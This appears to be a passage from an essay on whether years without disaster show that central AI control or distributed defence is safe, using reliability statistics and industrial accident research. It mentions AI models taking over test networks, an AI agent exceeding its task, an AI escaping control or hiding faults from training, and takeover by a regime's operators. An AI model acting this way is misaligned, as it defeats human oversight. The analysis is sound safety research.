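Supporters of distributed defence are right that 20 years without a disaster show little about a central regime, but the same is true of their own arrangement.

Engineers can often make up for a shortage of years by testing many copies at once. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000. This works because one copy can fail while the others keep running. A terminal failure of the whole arrangement for controlling AI would leave no other copies running, so adding defenders does not shorten the wait in the same way.

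### Testing and repairing

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether people could reach very high reliability by finding and fixing faults. This is close to what the argument from learning proposes. They used data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% between the first bug and the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the airliner standard after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

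Progress slows because the faults that cause failures most often are usually the first ones people find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

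A repair can also add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair could make a program. They say the only way to become confident in the repaired version is to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. This is a problem for the argument from learning, because defenders who keep repairing their systems may well be making them safer, but they never build up a long record without failures for the system they have now.

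The faults that remain after years of use may be worse than those that people have removed. In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, Epstein reports an observation by the software analyst Herb Hecht that rare conditions cause a disproportionate share of the failures in well-tested systems, and that the failures they cause are more severe. Epstein believes the same is true of chemical plants and nuclear facilities, but has no comparable data for them.

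Another approach is to combine several safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Three teams might each write a version of a program, and the computer would follow the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose the true rate of joint failure is one in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli note that engineers could test for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. The engineers might then conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

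Safeguards failing together is a realistic worry. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence when programs fail fairly often, but can never confirm it for extremely reliable ones. A central regime that relied on several layers of guards would face the same difficulty, as would a set of defenders who assumed that they would never all fail together.

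Safety engineers have partly adapted to these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines, designers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need more safety have to add separate protection instead of relying on a failure rate that nobody can check.

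### When the risk calculation is wrong

If a quiet record shows so little, people might calculate the hazard from theory instead, as the missile engineers did with their fault trees. But the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

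P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the reported risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument behind it is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about 1,000 times the reported figure.

Mistakes of this kind are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts in a well-developed science and knew how high the stakes were. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

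*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and suggests that its safety assessment might have a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance of being wrong. The paper treats this chance as the main part of an upper limit on the risk. The actual risk could be far smaller, because the collider could be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed.

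Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, a mistake could have made it much too low but only slightly too high, because there is almost no room for the true risk to be lower. A second, independent argument for safety helps, because both would have to fail. They also recommend checking whether a risk model correctly predicts smaller and more common disasters.

Frequent bounded failures have an advantage because people can use them to test a model's predictions. If a model predicts 50 serious break-ins a year among some group of defenders and they have 200, people know the model is wrong. A central regime's model might predict one incident in 40 years, and 20 years without one would neither support nor refute it. But a model can predict break-ins well and still be wrong about catastrophes.

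### Records that only survivors can read

A record without catastrophes may also mislead because nobody would be alive to read it if everyone had died. The idea that survivors see too few catastrophes for this reason is sometimes called the anthropic shadow.

Ord and colleagues describe a flawed safety argument from particle physics. Physicists had argued that an American accelerator was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Moon and stars are still there. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if most planets had been destroyed, everyone who looked would find their own planet intact, so Earth's survival alone did not show that the collisions were safe. They corrected for this using a model of how fast planets form, and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. By then the accelerator had been running for five years on the uncorrected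 argument.

It is less clear that a 20-year record needs such a correction. Imagine 1,000 worlds with a sound arrangement, whose terminal hazard is 0.1% a year, and 1,000 with a fragile one, whose hazard is 5% a year. After 20 years, about 980 of the sound worlds and 358 of the fragile ones will have survived. If the worlds have equal populations, a randomly chosen survivor has a 27% chance of living in a fragile world, down from 50% at the start. So 20 years without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety, but not strong evidence.

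A believer in the shadow could answer that survivors see the same thing in both kinds of world, so the chance should stay at 50%. The objection is that people were alive when the 20 years began and could have died, and that more of them died in the fragile worlds. This objection seems right for a record that began within living memory, but it is weaker for the billions of years before anyone existed.

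The dispute hardly affects the choice between central control and distributed defence, because any correction would weaken both records in the same way. It also doesn't apply to a permanent dictatorship, because many people would survive to observe it.

### When the hazard changes

The bound of 3/n assumes that the hazard is the same every year. If it varies, the record only limits the total of the past hazards. Suppose an arrangement has a hazard of 0.1% a year for 18 years and 20% a year for the next two. It has a 63% chance of getting through all 20 years without a catastrophe, even though its current hazard is well above the 14% ceiling calculated by assuming a constant hazard.

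The hazard can also fall, and if the argument from learning is right, it will, because people repair what breaks. An old record may then make an arrangement look more dangerous than it now is. Butler and Finelli note that a changing failure rate makes the statistical problem harder, because engineers must estimate the rate separately for each point in time.

Tests of AI hacking show how quickly a record can become outdated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can take them over. One of them, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Eight other models in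 the same comparison had made at least 95 attempts without finishing. Treating those attempts as repeated trials of one fixed risk would have put the chance of success below about 3%.

Mythos Preview at first failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. AISI also measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend.

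AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The rule for zero failures also applies here, so 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to withstand attacks for much longer.

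AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was actively defending the network, so these results do not measure the hazard for any real company. The danger to real networks also depends on who can use such models and on whether defenders use them to find weaknesses first. But a network that has kept out every intruder for 20 years, whether it belongs to a hospital or to a single licensed project, faced weaker attackers for nearly all of that time. To show that its yearly hazard is below 1%, its owners would need about 300 years without a break-in under unchanged conditions, but in 2026 AI models went from first taking over AISI's small network to taking over its hardest one in about eight months.

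## How small failures are related to large ones

Small failures could help to prevent large ones if the two share causes, because people can study a small failure and remove its cause. Small failures could also help by using up something that would otherwise build up and feed a large failure, as a small fire burns dead wood. This would work even if the two had no causes in common and nobody studied the small failure.

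### Heinrich's triangle

Safety managers have relied on the shared-cause assumption since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Heinrich believed that accidents without injury mostly have the same causes as major injuries. From an insurance company's records, he estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

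A ratio between small and large failures doesn't imply that they have the same causes. Suppose a refinery has 100 small failures a year, 90 from wet floors and 10 from faulty valves. It also has a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, and the valves account for nine-tenths of that risk. If the managers dry the floors, small failures fall by 90%, but the chance of a disaster falls only to 0.9%. If they replace the valves, small failures fall by 10% and the chance of a disaster falls to 0.1%. A manager who tracked only the total number of failures would dry the floors first.

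Fred Manuele, a safety specialist who followed Heinrich's principles into the 1960s, came to think that this mistake is common. *How to Improve Results* (Manuele, 2018) draws on more than 1,900 accident investigation reports and concludes that fatal and serious accidents often have different causes from frequent minor ones. Manuele also distrusts the numbers in the triangle, because Heinrich changed the conclusions between editions without explanation and because ordinary reporting would be unlikely to produce ten reports of harmless accidents for every report of an injury.

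Insurance data partly support Manuele. Between 2005 and 2009, American workers' compensation claims of less than $2,000 became 25% less frequent, while claims of $250,000 or more became only 9% less frequent. If all these injuries had the same causes, we would expect both kinds of claim to fall at about the same rate. The expensive claims did fall, however, which may be because the two kinds of injury share some causes or because employers worked on each kind separately.

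Other researchers found different triangles. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) reports British figures of 48 accidents without injury for each reportable injury in food manufacturing, and 3,569 in construction. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check them. Paul Difford, who answered one of Manuele's criticisms of Heinrich, pointed out that no research shows Heinrich was wrong. But he also doubts that all accidents share causes, and reads Heinrich mainly as advice to look for common causes when investigating accidents.

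Rebbitt also cites a study of construction by Mendeloff and Burns, who found that American states with low rates of non-fatal injury had high death rates. This may be weaker evidence against the triangle than it seems, because the pattern could come from underreporting. Employers can hide a sprained wrist much more easily than a death, so a state where they often hide injuries will seem to have few injuries for its number of deaths.

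### The evidence from American mines

Yorio and Moore (2018), two researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, ran the largest test of the triangle in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. They studied 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine that had more nonfatal incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

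For each kind of incident, they estimated an odds ratio, the number by which one more incident multiplies the odds of a death in the following year. They first analyzed each kind separately. Then they put all four into one model with the hours worked at the mine, because a larger mine will have more injuries and more deaths even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

| Incident in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio, taken separately | Odds ratio, allowing for hours and other incidents |
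|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each kind of incident predicted deaths when considered separately, but much of this was due to size. After adjusting for size, a disabling injury raised the odds of a death by 37%, compared with more than sixfold before, and the two most common kinds of injury no longer predicted deaths. Near misses remained a significant predictor, although each one raised the odds by only 2%.

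The results also don't form a neat triangle in which more severe incidents predict deaths better. Injuries that kept someone off work predicted deaths slightly worse than injuries that did not. Yorio and Moore therefore measured severity instead by the total number of days that workers at each mine lost or spent on restricted duty. They corrected these results in March 2018. Compared with mines that lost no days, the odds of a death the next year were 2.55 times as high at mines that lost 1 to 16 days, 6.30 times as high at those that lost 17 to 100, and 17.34 times as high at those that lost more than 100.

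This is the expected pattern, but size again explains much of it. After adjustment for hours worked, the three figures fall to 0.95, 1.75 and 2.69, and the first is not significant. Yorio and Moore also tried various groupings and reported the ones that separated the effects distinctly, so the pattern may be less clear in new data. They conclude that no fixed ratio exists and that the triangle depends on how one defines severity.

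The article estimates that about 83 near misses predict as much additional risk as one disabling injury, apparently by dividing the two percentage increases. But odds ratios multiply, so 25 near misses in the same model would multiply the odds by 1.08 to the power of 25, or about 6.8, which is more than one disabling injury does. Near misses may therefore be more informative than the article suggests, at least before the adjustment for size.

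Their best evidence for shared causes is that about three-quarters of the near misses were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or working face of a mine. These near misses are the same kind of event as a fatal accident, because whether a fall kills someone depends largely on whether anyone is in its path. A stronger roof prevents both the fatal falls and the harmless ones.

Even here, the fact that small accidents predict deaths at the same mine does not prove that the two share a cause. Nearly half the mines were sand and gravel operations, and the model has no term for the type of mine. Frequent roof falls may partly indicate that a mine is underground, where people can also die from gas or machinery. Propping up the roof would not prevent those deaths. Researchers could test for a shared cause more directly by comparing the causes of small and fatal accidents, or by following mines that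 reduced one kind of incident to see which deaths became rarer.

Yorio and Moore did neither, and in ISHN's *The "safety triangle"* (2018) Yorio names common causes as a subject for future research. Earlier studies that compared causes disagree. Yorio and Moore cite one on British railways that found consistent causes for minor and severe events, and another that found different ones. They still expect that reducing lesser incidents will reduce deaths by some unknown proportion. That seems likely for roof falls, but the regressions don't establish it for mining accidents in general.

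The study is also about deaths that usually happened one at a time. Yorio and Moore counted a year with many deaths at a mine the same as a year with one, so their results provide little evidence about whether minor injuries predict an explosion that kills everyone underground.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack, and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker.

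BP's injury rates had been falling before the explosion. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel found that BP had emphasised personal safety, the prevention of ordinary injuries to workers, and had mistaken its progress for a sign of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Handrails and safety boots reduce falls and crushed toes, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling.

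The same mistake affected the government's inspections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had done only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite fatal accidents at the refinery over two decades. In Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, an investigator explains that OSHA concentrated on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to rare catastrophes. Frequent failures can make a catastrophe more likely if they take up the time of the people who should be preventing it.

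Texas City also had more useful small failures, which seem to have shared causes with the large one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) documents earlier incidents in the system that released the liquid and earlier upsets in the same tower during start-up. It also describes a 2002 study that warned of a major accident at the site. But managers needed to look at the right failures and act on them.

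Manuele reports a similar pattern on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where an explosion killed 11 people in 2010. BP and Transocean, which operated the rig, celebrated good injury rates while dangerous conditions accumulated.

Bad management could be a cause of both minor and major accidents. Manuele partly supports this by quoting the psychologist James Reason, who thought that hidden faults in an organisation can both encourage unsafe acts and weaken the barriers against disaster. A company that neglects maintenance may well have more falls and more explosions. But BP reduced its injuries without making its refineries acceptably safe, so a shared cause can be hard to detect from the injury rate.

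### Does putting out small fires cause large ones?

Forest fires are the most familiar example of relief. If firefighters put out a small fire, the wood it would have burned stays there as fuel for the next one. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues call this the suppression paradox and treat it as well established in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (2024). They study a different effect, the suppression bias. Mild fires are much easier to put out than intense ones, so most of the fires that still burn are intense.

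Researchers simulated millions of fires, running each ignition with the same weather and fuel under several suppression policies. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 4% of the burned area with no suppression and 91% with maximum suppression. Maximum suppression also more than doubled the average share of a fire's area that burned at high severity. The rise in average severity was about as large as the effect of 102 years of climate change.

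These results don't show that relief works, because no simulated fire affected a later one. The model left out the extra fuel that suppression leaves behind, so putting out a mild fire could not make the next fire worse. Suppose 100 fires start and firefighters put out the 99 mild ones. Every remaining fire is then severe, but there is still only one. Kreider and colleagues point out that suppression reduces the total area burned. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a modelling study of Mediterranean landscapes, found that strong active suppression reduced it by up to about 89%.

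The same bias could affect a comparison of central control with distributed defence. If a central regime prevents nearly all small failures, its remaining failures will be severe on average, even if it has fewer severe failures than the distributed defenders. If central regimes fail rarely but badly, the reason may only be that they prevent small failures well. A fair comparison would count the severe failures under each arrangement.

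Kreider and colleagues did find a danger in successful suppression. As the simulated climate became drier, the burned area doubled every 14 years under maximum suppression and every 39 years without it. The burned area started much lower under suppression, but it grew faster as more fires became too intense to put out. A central regime with good guards could likewise have very few failures for years and then a rapid increase, if attackers became too capable for the guards to stop. This could happen even if the earlier successes had not caused any hazard to build up.

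Burning off fuel in small fires may still be important in real forests. Kreider and colleagues expect suppression to have a larger effect in reality than in their model, because real suppression also leaves more fuel. But foresters can remove fuel by deliberately setting small fires when the weather lets them keep the fires under control. So even if small failures relieve a hazard, a central authority might be able to cause them itself.

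### Blackouts and delayed repairs

In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues report that the sizes of power grid blackouts follow a power law over much of their range. In a simple power law, the chance that a blackout exceeds a given size is inversely proportional to that size, so blackouts ten times as large are a tenth as frequent. Large blackouts are therefore much more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average.

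Carreras, Dobson and their colleagues explain this with models of a grid that engineers keep upgrading. Growing demand pushes the power lines closer to their limits. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines that failed, which moves the grid away from its limits. If operators prevent small blackouts without adding capacity, engineers make fewer upgrades while demand continues to grow. More lines are then close to their limits when something goes wrong, and large blackouts can become more frequent.

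It is uncertain how well this describes real grids. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* analyses 19 years of North American blackouts and questions the models' underlying theory that grids naturally settle into a critical state where a disturbance of any size can occur. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, report that more recent studies found most blackouts were either very small or very large, with few in between. They try to reconcile the two views by showing how the distribution of blackout sizes depends on the model's parameters, such as how much overload a line can tolerate.

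The distribution of blackout sizes affects how much engineers can learn from small blackouts. If it follows a power law, they can count many small blackouts and roughly estimate how often larger ones will happen. If blackouts are all either very small or very large, the rate of small ones might stay the same while the chance of a very large one changed. Anyone estimating an AI control regime's risk of terminal failure from its bounded failures also has to assume a distribution, and nobody has data on terminal failures to check it.

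Even if the model is right, a small blackout makes the grid safer only because engineers respond by adding capacity. The blackout itself does not remove a source of danger the way a fire burns up wood. If engineers added the same capacity on a regular schedule, the grid would not need the small blackouts. The model is therefore closer to the argument from learning than to the argument from relief, and it relies on organisations making repairs after they fail.

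### What could build up around AI

Relief would work with AI only if some danger grew while people prevented small failures and shrank when those failures happened.

Complacency is one possible link between small failures and large ones. The Baker Panel's report warns that time without an accident can make people complacent, so that they let controls deteriorate and forget lessons: "People can forget to be afraid." Operators of a central AI regime could become careless after ten quiet years, and a small accident might make them careful again. But the Texas City refinery had fatal accidents before 2005, and they evidently did not make its operators careful enough to prevent the explosion that year. A regime could also try to keep its staff alert with drills, so small accidents might not be necessary even where they help.

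Another candidate is the gap between attackers' abilities and the strength of defences. It resembles growing demand on a power grid, since AI models keep getting better at hacking whether or not anyone breaks into a particular network. But a break-in does not close the gap. If a thief steals one employee's password, the other passwords are as weak as before. The defences improve only if someone learns from the theft and strengthens them, which again requires information.

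The cheap computing power that Buterin expects within a few years might be the closest equivalent to dead wood. If a central regime kept dangerous capabilities from everyone until then, people who escaped its control could suddenly do much more than any earlier attacker, and society would have had no practice at coping with them. But small misuses would not use up computing power the way small fires use up dead wood. They would help only by prompting people to build defences.

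Training could produce something like the suppression bias. If developers correct every fault they can see in an AI, the remaining faults will mostly be ones they cannot see. Leaving the visible faults alone would not remove the hidden ones, although training might make matters worse if it taught the AI to conceal its behaviour. Developers would then have a reason to change how they train, but they could do so without letting an AI cause accidents in the world.

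Some bounded failures could reduce the remaining danger even if no one learns from them. For example, a break-in might bankrupt a careless company, leaving one fewer careless holder of a dangerous model. But if the thief has copied the model, someone worse now has it. Similarly, a company that pays a ransom gives the attackers money for their next attack. A small security failure can therefore increase the remaining danger, unlike a small fire, which burns fuel that could feed a larger one.

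Nobody seems to have identified a built-up hazard in AI that small failures reliably reduce. The argument that small failures prevent large ones therefore has to rest mostly on what people learn from the small ones, and on which causes the two share.

### Which AI failures have small versions

Some bounded failures plausibly share a cause with a terminal one. The resemblance is never complete.

| Bounded failure | Related terminal failure | Plausible shared cause | Where the resemblance may end |
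|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen credential to enter a company's network | Theft of a model that could cause a global catastrophe | Too many people have access, and nobody checks unusual log-ins | A foreign state might recruit a trusted employee instead |
| An AI agent goes beyond its task to get a better result | An AI escapes human control for good | Training rewards results more than respect for limits, and containment is weak | A more capable AI might behave well until it could no longer be stopped |
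| A laboratory sends dangerous DNA to a customer it failed to check | An engineered pandemic that ends the chance of recovery | Screening is slow or easy to avoid | An attacker might make the DNA without a supplier |
| A faulty update stops many hospitals' computers for a day | Most defenders fail at once during an attack | They all depend on the same software | An attacker could keep the systems from recovering |

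These are judgements about causes, and investigators would have to test them case by case. A stolen credential is useful evidence about model theft if the thief exploited a weakness that is also present where dangerous models are kept. If the victim was a school that had not updated its software for ten years, the theft is probably weak evidence about a well-guarded data centre. Most break-ins under distributed defence may be of this second kind, and like OSHA's injury statistics, they could draw investigators towards the sites with the most incidents and away from those with the most dangerous models.

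A small version of a central regime's seizure by its own operators is harder to find. An inspector might favour a friend's company, or an official might use a restricted model to spy on a rival. These minor abuses may share a cause with a seizure of power, because both are easier when nobody outside the regime can check its staff, so investigating them could help. But operators planning to seize power would have good reason to avoid petty abuses, and they could seize it simply by refusing to give up their positions when the law required it.

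Ordinary security failures would give little warning of a takeover by the people in charge. Guards who never lose a password and always obey orders make theft less likely, but they could also make it easier for their commanders to seize power. A central regime could therefore have an excellent record of preventing theft and still be dangerous to everyone else, much as BP's injury rates improved while its refineries remained unsafe. Break-ins at hospitals and software companies would not reveal this danger either. Distributed defence may be less vulnerable to a takeover, but that advantage comes from spreading power, not from learning from small failures.

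A capability that no AI has had before is another likely exception. Until a model can design a new kind of weapon, there are no small accidents with such models to learn from. Whatever people have learned from weaker models, the first serious use could depend on a weakness that nobody has exploited before, and it might be terminal. The more of the terminal hazard comes from failures like this, the lower the transfer share, *s*, however many smaller failures people have repaired.

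## Whether failures lead to improvement, and for whom

Small failures that share a cause with terminal ones help prevent them only if people find and remove that cause. The third premise of the argument from learning is that people do so, and that the fix then reaches other defenders with the same weakness. Researchers have tested this premise mainly in industries where failures are easy to count.

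### Rocket launches

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, where failures are hard to hide and were once fairly common. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used a regression to estimate how an organisation's earlier successes and failures changed the chance that a launch would fail. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail on a later launch than those with no failures on record, and organisations seemed to learn little from past success.

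They also estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If organisations went on forgetting at the same rate, they would keep about 56% of a failure's lessons after five years and about 10% after 20. A central regime that failed once in 20 years would then have lost most of the lesson by its next failure, while defenders who failed every year would get frequent reminders.

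The space shuttle program suggests why organizations might learn more from failures than from successes. In 2002, insulating foam broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA hardly investigated. A few months later, foam struck Columbia during launch, and the shuttle and its seven crew were lost. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai attributes the difference to NASA having regarded the Atlantis flight as a success (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

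### Learning in random data

Madsen and Desai's result may be partly an artefact of their method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, lists their study among several that use the same basic method. For each attempt, a researcher counts the organisation's earlier successes and failures and uses the two totals to predict whether the attempt will fail. The paper applies this method to simulated histories of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure whatever happened before. No learning is possible in these histories, yet the method finds statistically significant evidence of learning from failure in most of them.

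One cause of the error is the way the totals grow. Suppose a company succeeds nine times, fails, succeeds 14 times and fails again. Among the attempts it made with no failures on record, the only failure came last, when its total of successes was highest. The same is true of the attempts it made with one failure on record, because each failure raises the total of failures and so starts a new group. Within every group, then, failure goes with a high total of successes, which makes success look harmful in the regression. But the real risk stays at 1% however many successes accumulate, so the regression can only fit the data if past failures look helpful.

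The other cause is that an unlucky year stays in a running total permanently, whereas the usual tests of statistical significance assume that the influence of past luck fades. Researchers who apply these tests to running totals will therefore find "significant" results much too often.

The paper then examines American liver transplants, counting an operation as a failure if the patient died the same day or the next. By the standard method, transplant centres appeared to learn a great deal from these deaths. But when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones, which could not reflect any learning, the apparent learning was about twice as large.

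The researchers' improved test drops the running totals and measures whether a death changes the risk for the next patients at the same centre. In simulations, it detected learning when it was present and not otherwise. Across more than 111,000 real transplants from 1989 to 2011, the usual risk of an immediate death was a little over 1%, and it was about 0.7 percentage points higher after a previous one. The uncertainty is large, and deaths further back had no clear relation to later ones. The researchers found no direct evidence that centres learned from their failures.

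However, the test measures only quick improvement at the centre where the patient died, so it would miss a team that changed its methods over several years. It also adjusts for differences between calendar years, so if a death at one hospital led every hospital to adopt a safer technique, the adjustment would hide the benefit. According to the paper, organisations may still learn from failure, and extra variables may have protected some earlier studies from the error. In Madsen and Desai's model, for example, the effect of experience fades over time, which may reduce the problem. Their result could be right, but the figures of 89% and 34% are too uncertain to support a calculation about AI.

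People who watch organisations from the inside are mostly pessimistic about whether they learn from failure. The same paper quotes Amy Edmondson, a management researcher who asks executives what share of the failures in their organisations deserve blame. They usually say 2% to 5%, but when she asks what share they treat as blameworthy, they say 70% to 90%, so employees have good reason to keep quiet. She and her colleague Tucker also studied nurses and found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff dealt with every day.

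The idea that failure leads to success may be attractive for reasons unrelated to its truth. *Success follows failure less often than expected, study finds* (2024) describes 11 experiments with more than 1,800 participants. In one, participants greatly overestimated how many nurses, lawyers and teachers pass their licensing exams after failing them.

### Near misses that reassure people

People can learn from a near miss only if they see it as a warning, and they often take it as good news. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss in which luck prevented the failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people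 who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily concluded that failure was less probable.

This is not always a mistake. If a thief gets through two doors and is stopped by the third, the owner has learned something about all three. But it matters whether the third door held because of its lock or because the thief happened to drop the key. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, which summarises this research for workplace health specialists, reports that people take far fewer precautions when they hear about a near miss as proof of good protection. When they hear that only luck prevented the accident, the reassurance disappears, but they take no more precautions than people who heard nothing.

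Tinsley argues that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. According to Design World, foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven launches before Columbia's last. Such histories show there was something to learn, but they are weaker evidence of how often a near miss is followed by a disaster, because people rarely write histories of near misses that led to nothing.

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 and found that American airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses. Some of the improvement after an airline's own accidents could be a return to normal after a run of bad luck, which is harder to tell from learning when an airline is compared with itself. That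 would not explain the improvement after other airlines' accidents.

Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives two conditions for learning from a near miss. The near miss must belong to a category that people already recognise, and they must know that events in this category have caused accidents. So airlines learned mainly from the kinds of near miss that had already led to crashes. If operators of dangerous AI systems behave the same way, they will tend to overlook events that nearly cause a terminal failure, because there has never been a terminal failure from which they could learn to recognise the category.

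The Southwest Flight 1455 accident fit an existing category. In March 2000, the pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, and the plane went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Crews had landed this way before without trouble, and each safe landing had made the risk seem more normal.

Near misses can be hard to interpret, even for careful analysts. During one month, surveillance equipment at Atlanta's airport recorded 21 occasions when aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. Memphis had only five, but it had 16,433 encounters between aircraft compared with Atlanta's 253,360, so its rate was nearly four times as high. The airline researchers also point out that a busy airport with many close encounters may be heading for a collision, or its controllers may be especially good at handling aircraft that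 are close together.

### How lessons travel in aviation

Aviation is probably the strongest case for the argument from learning. Hundreds of airlines operate independently, and when one has an accident, public investigators look for the cause and publish their findings. The system also collects reports of events that harmed nobody, but this reporting was set up only in response to a disaster.

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had trouble with the wording that air traffic controllers used to clear aircraft for an approach. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew unsure how low it could descend flew into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says that United had shared its warning only within the company. But Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting system, says in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*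 that United had also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union explained that the agency that punishes pilots could not also collect their confessions. NASA, which had no power over pilots, took over in April 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

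A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can avoid a fine or suspension by sending NASA a report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Two analysts read each report, may phone the sender for details, and remove the sender's name before anything enters the public database. By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, though it can't order anyone to act on the alerts. Pilots have still benefited from the reports, for example through the rule against unnecessary talk in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight.

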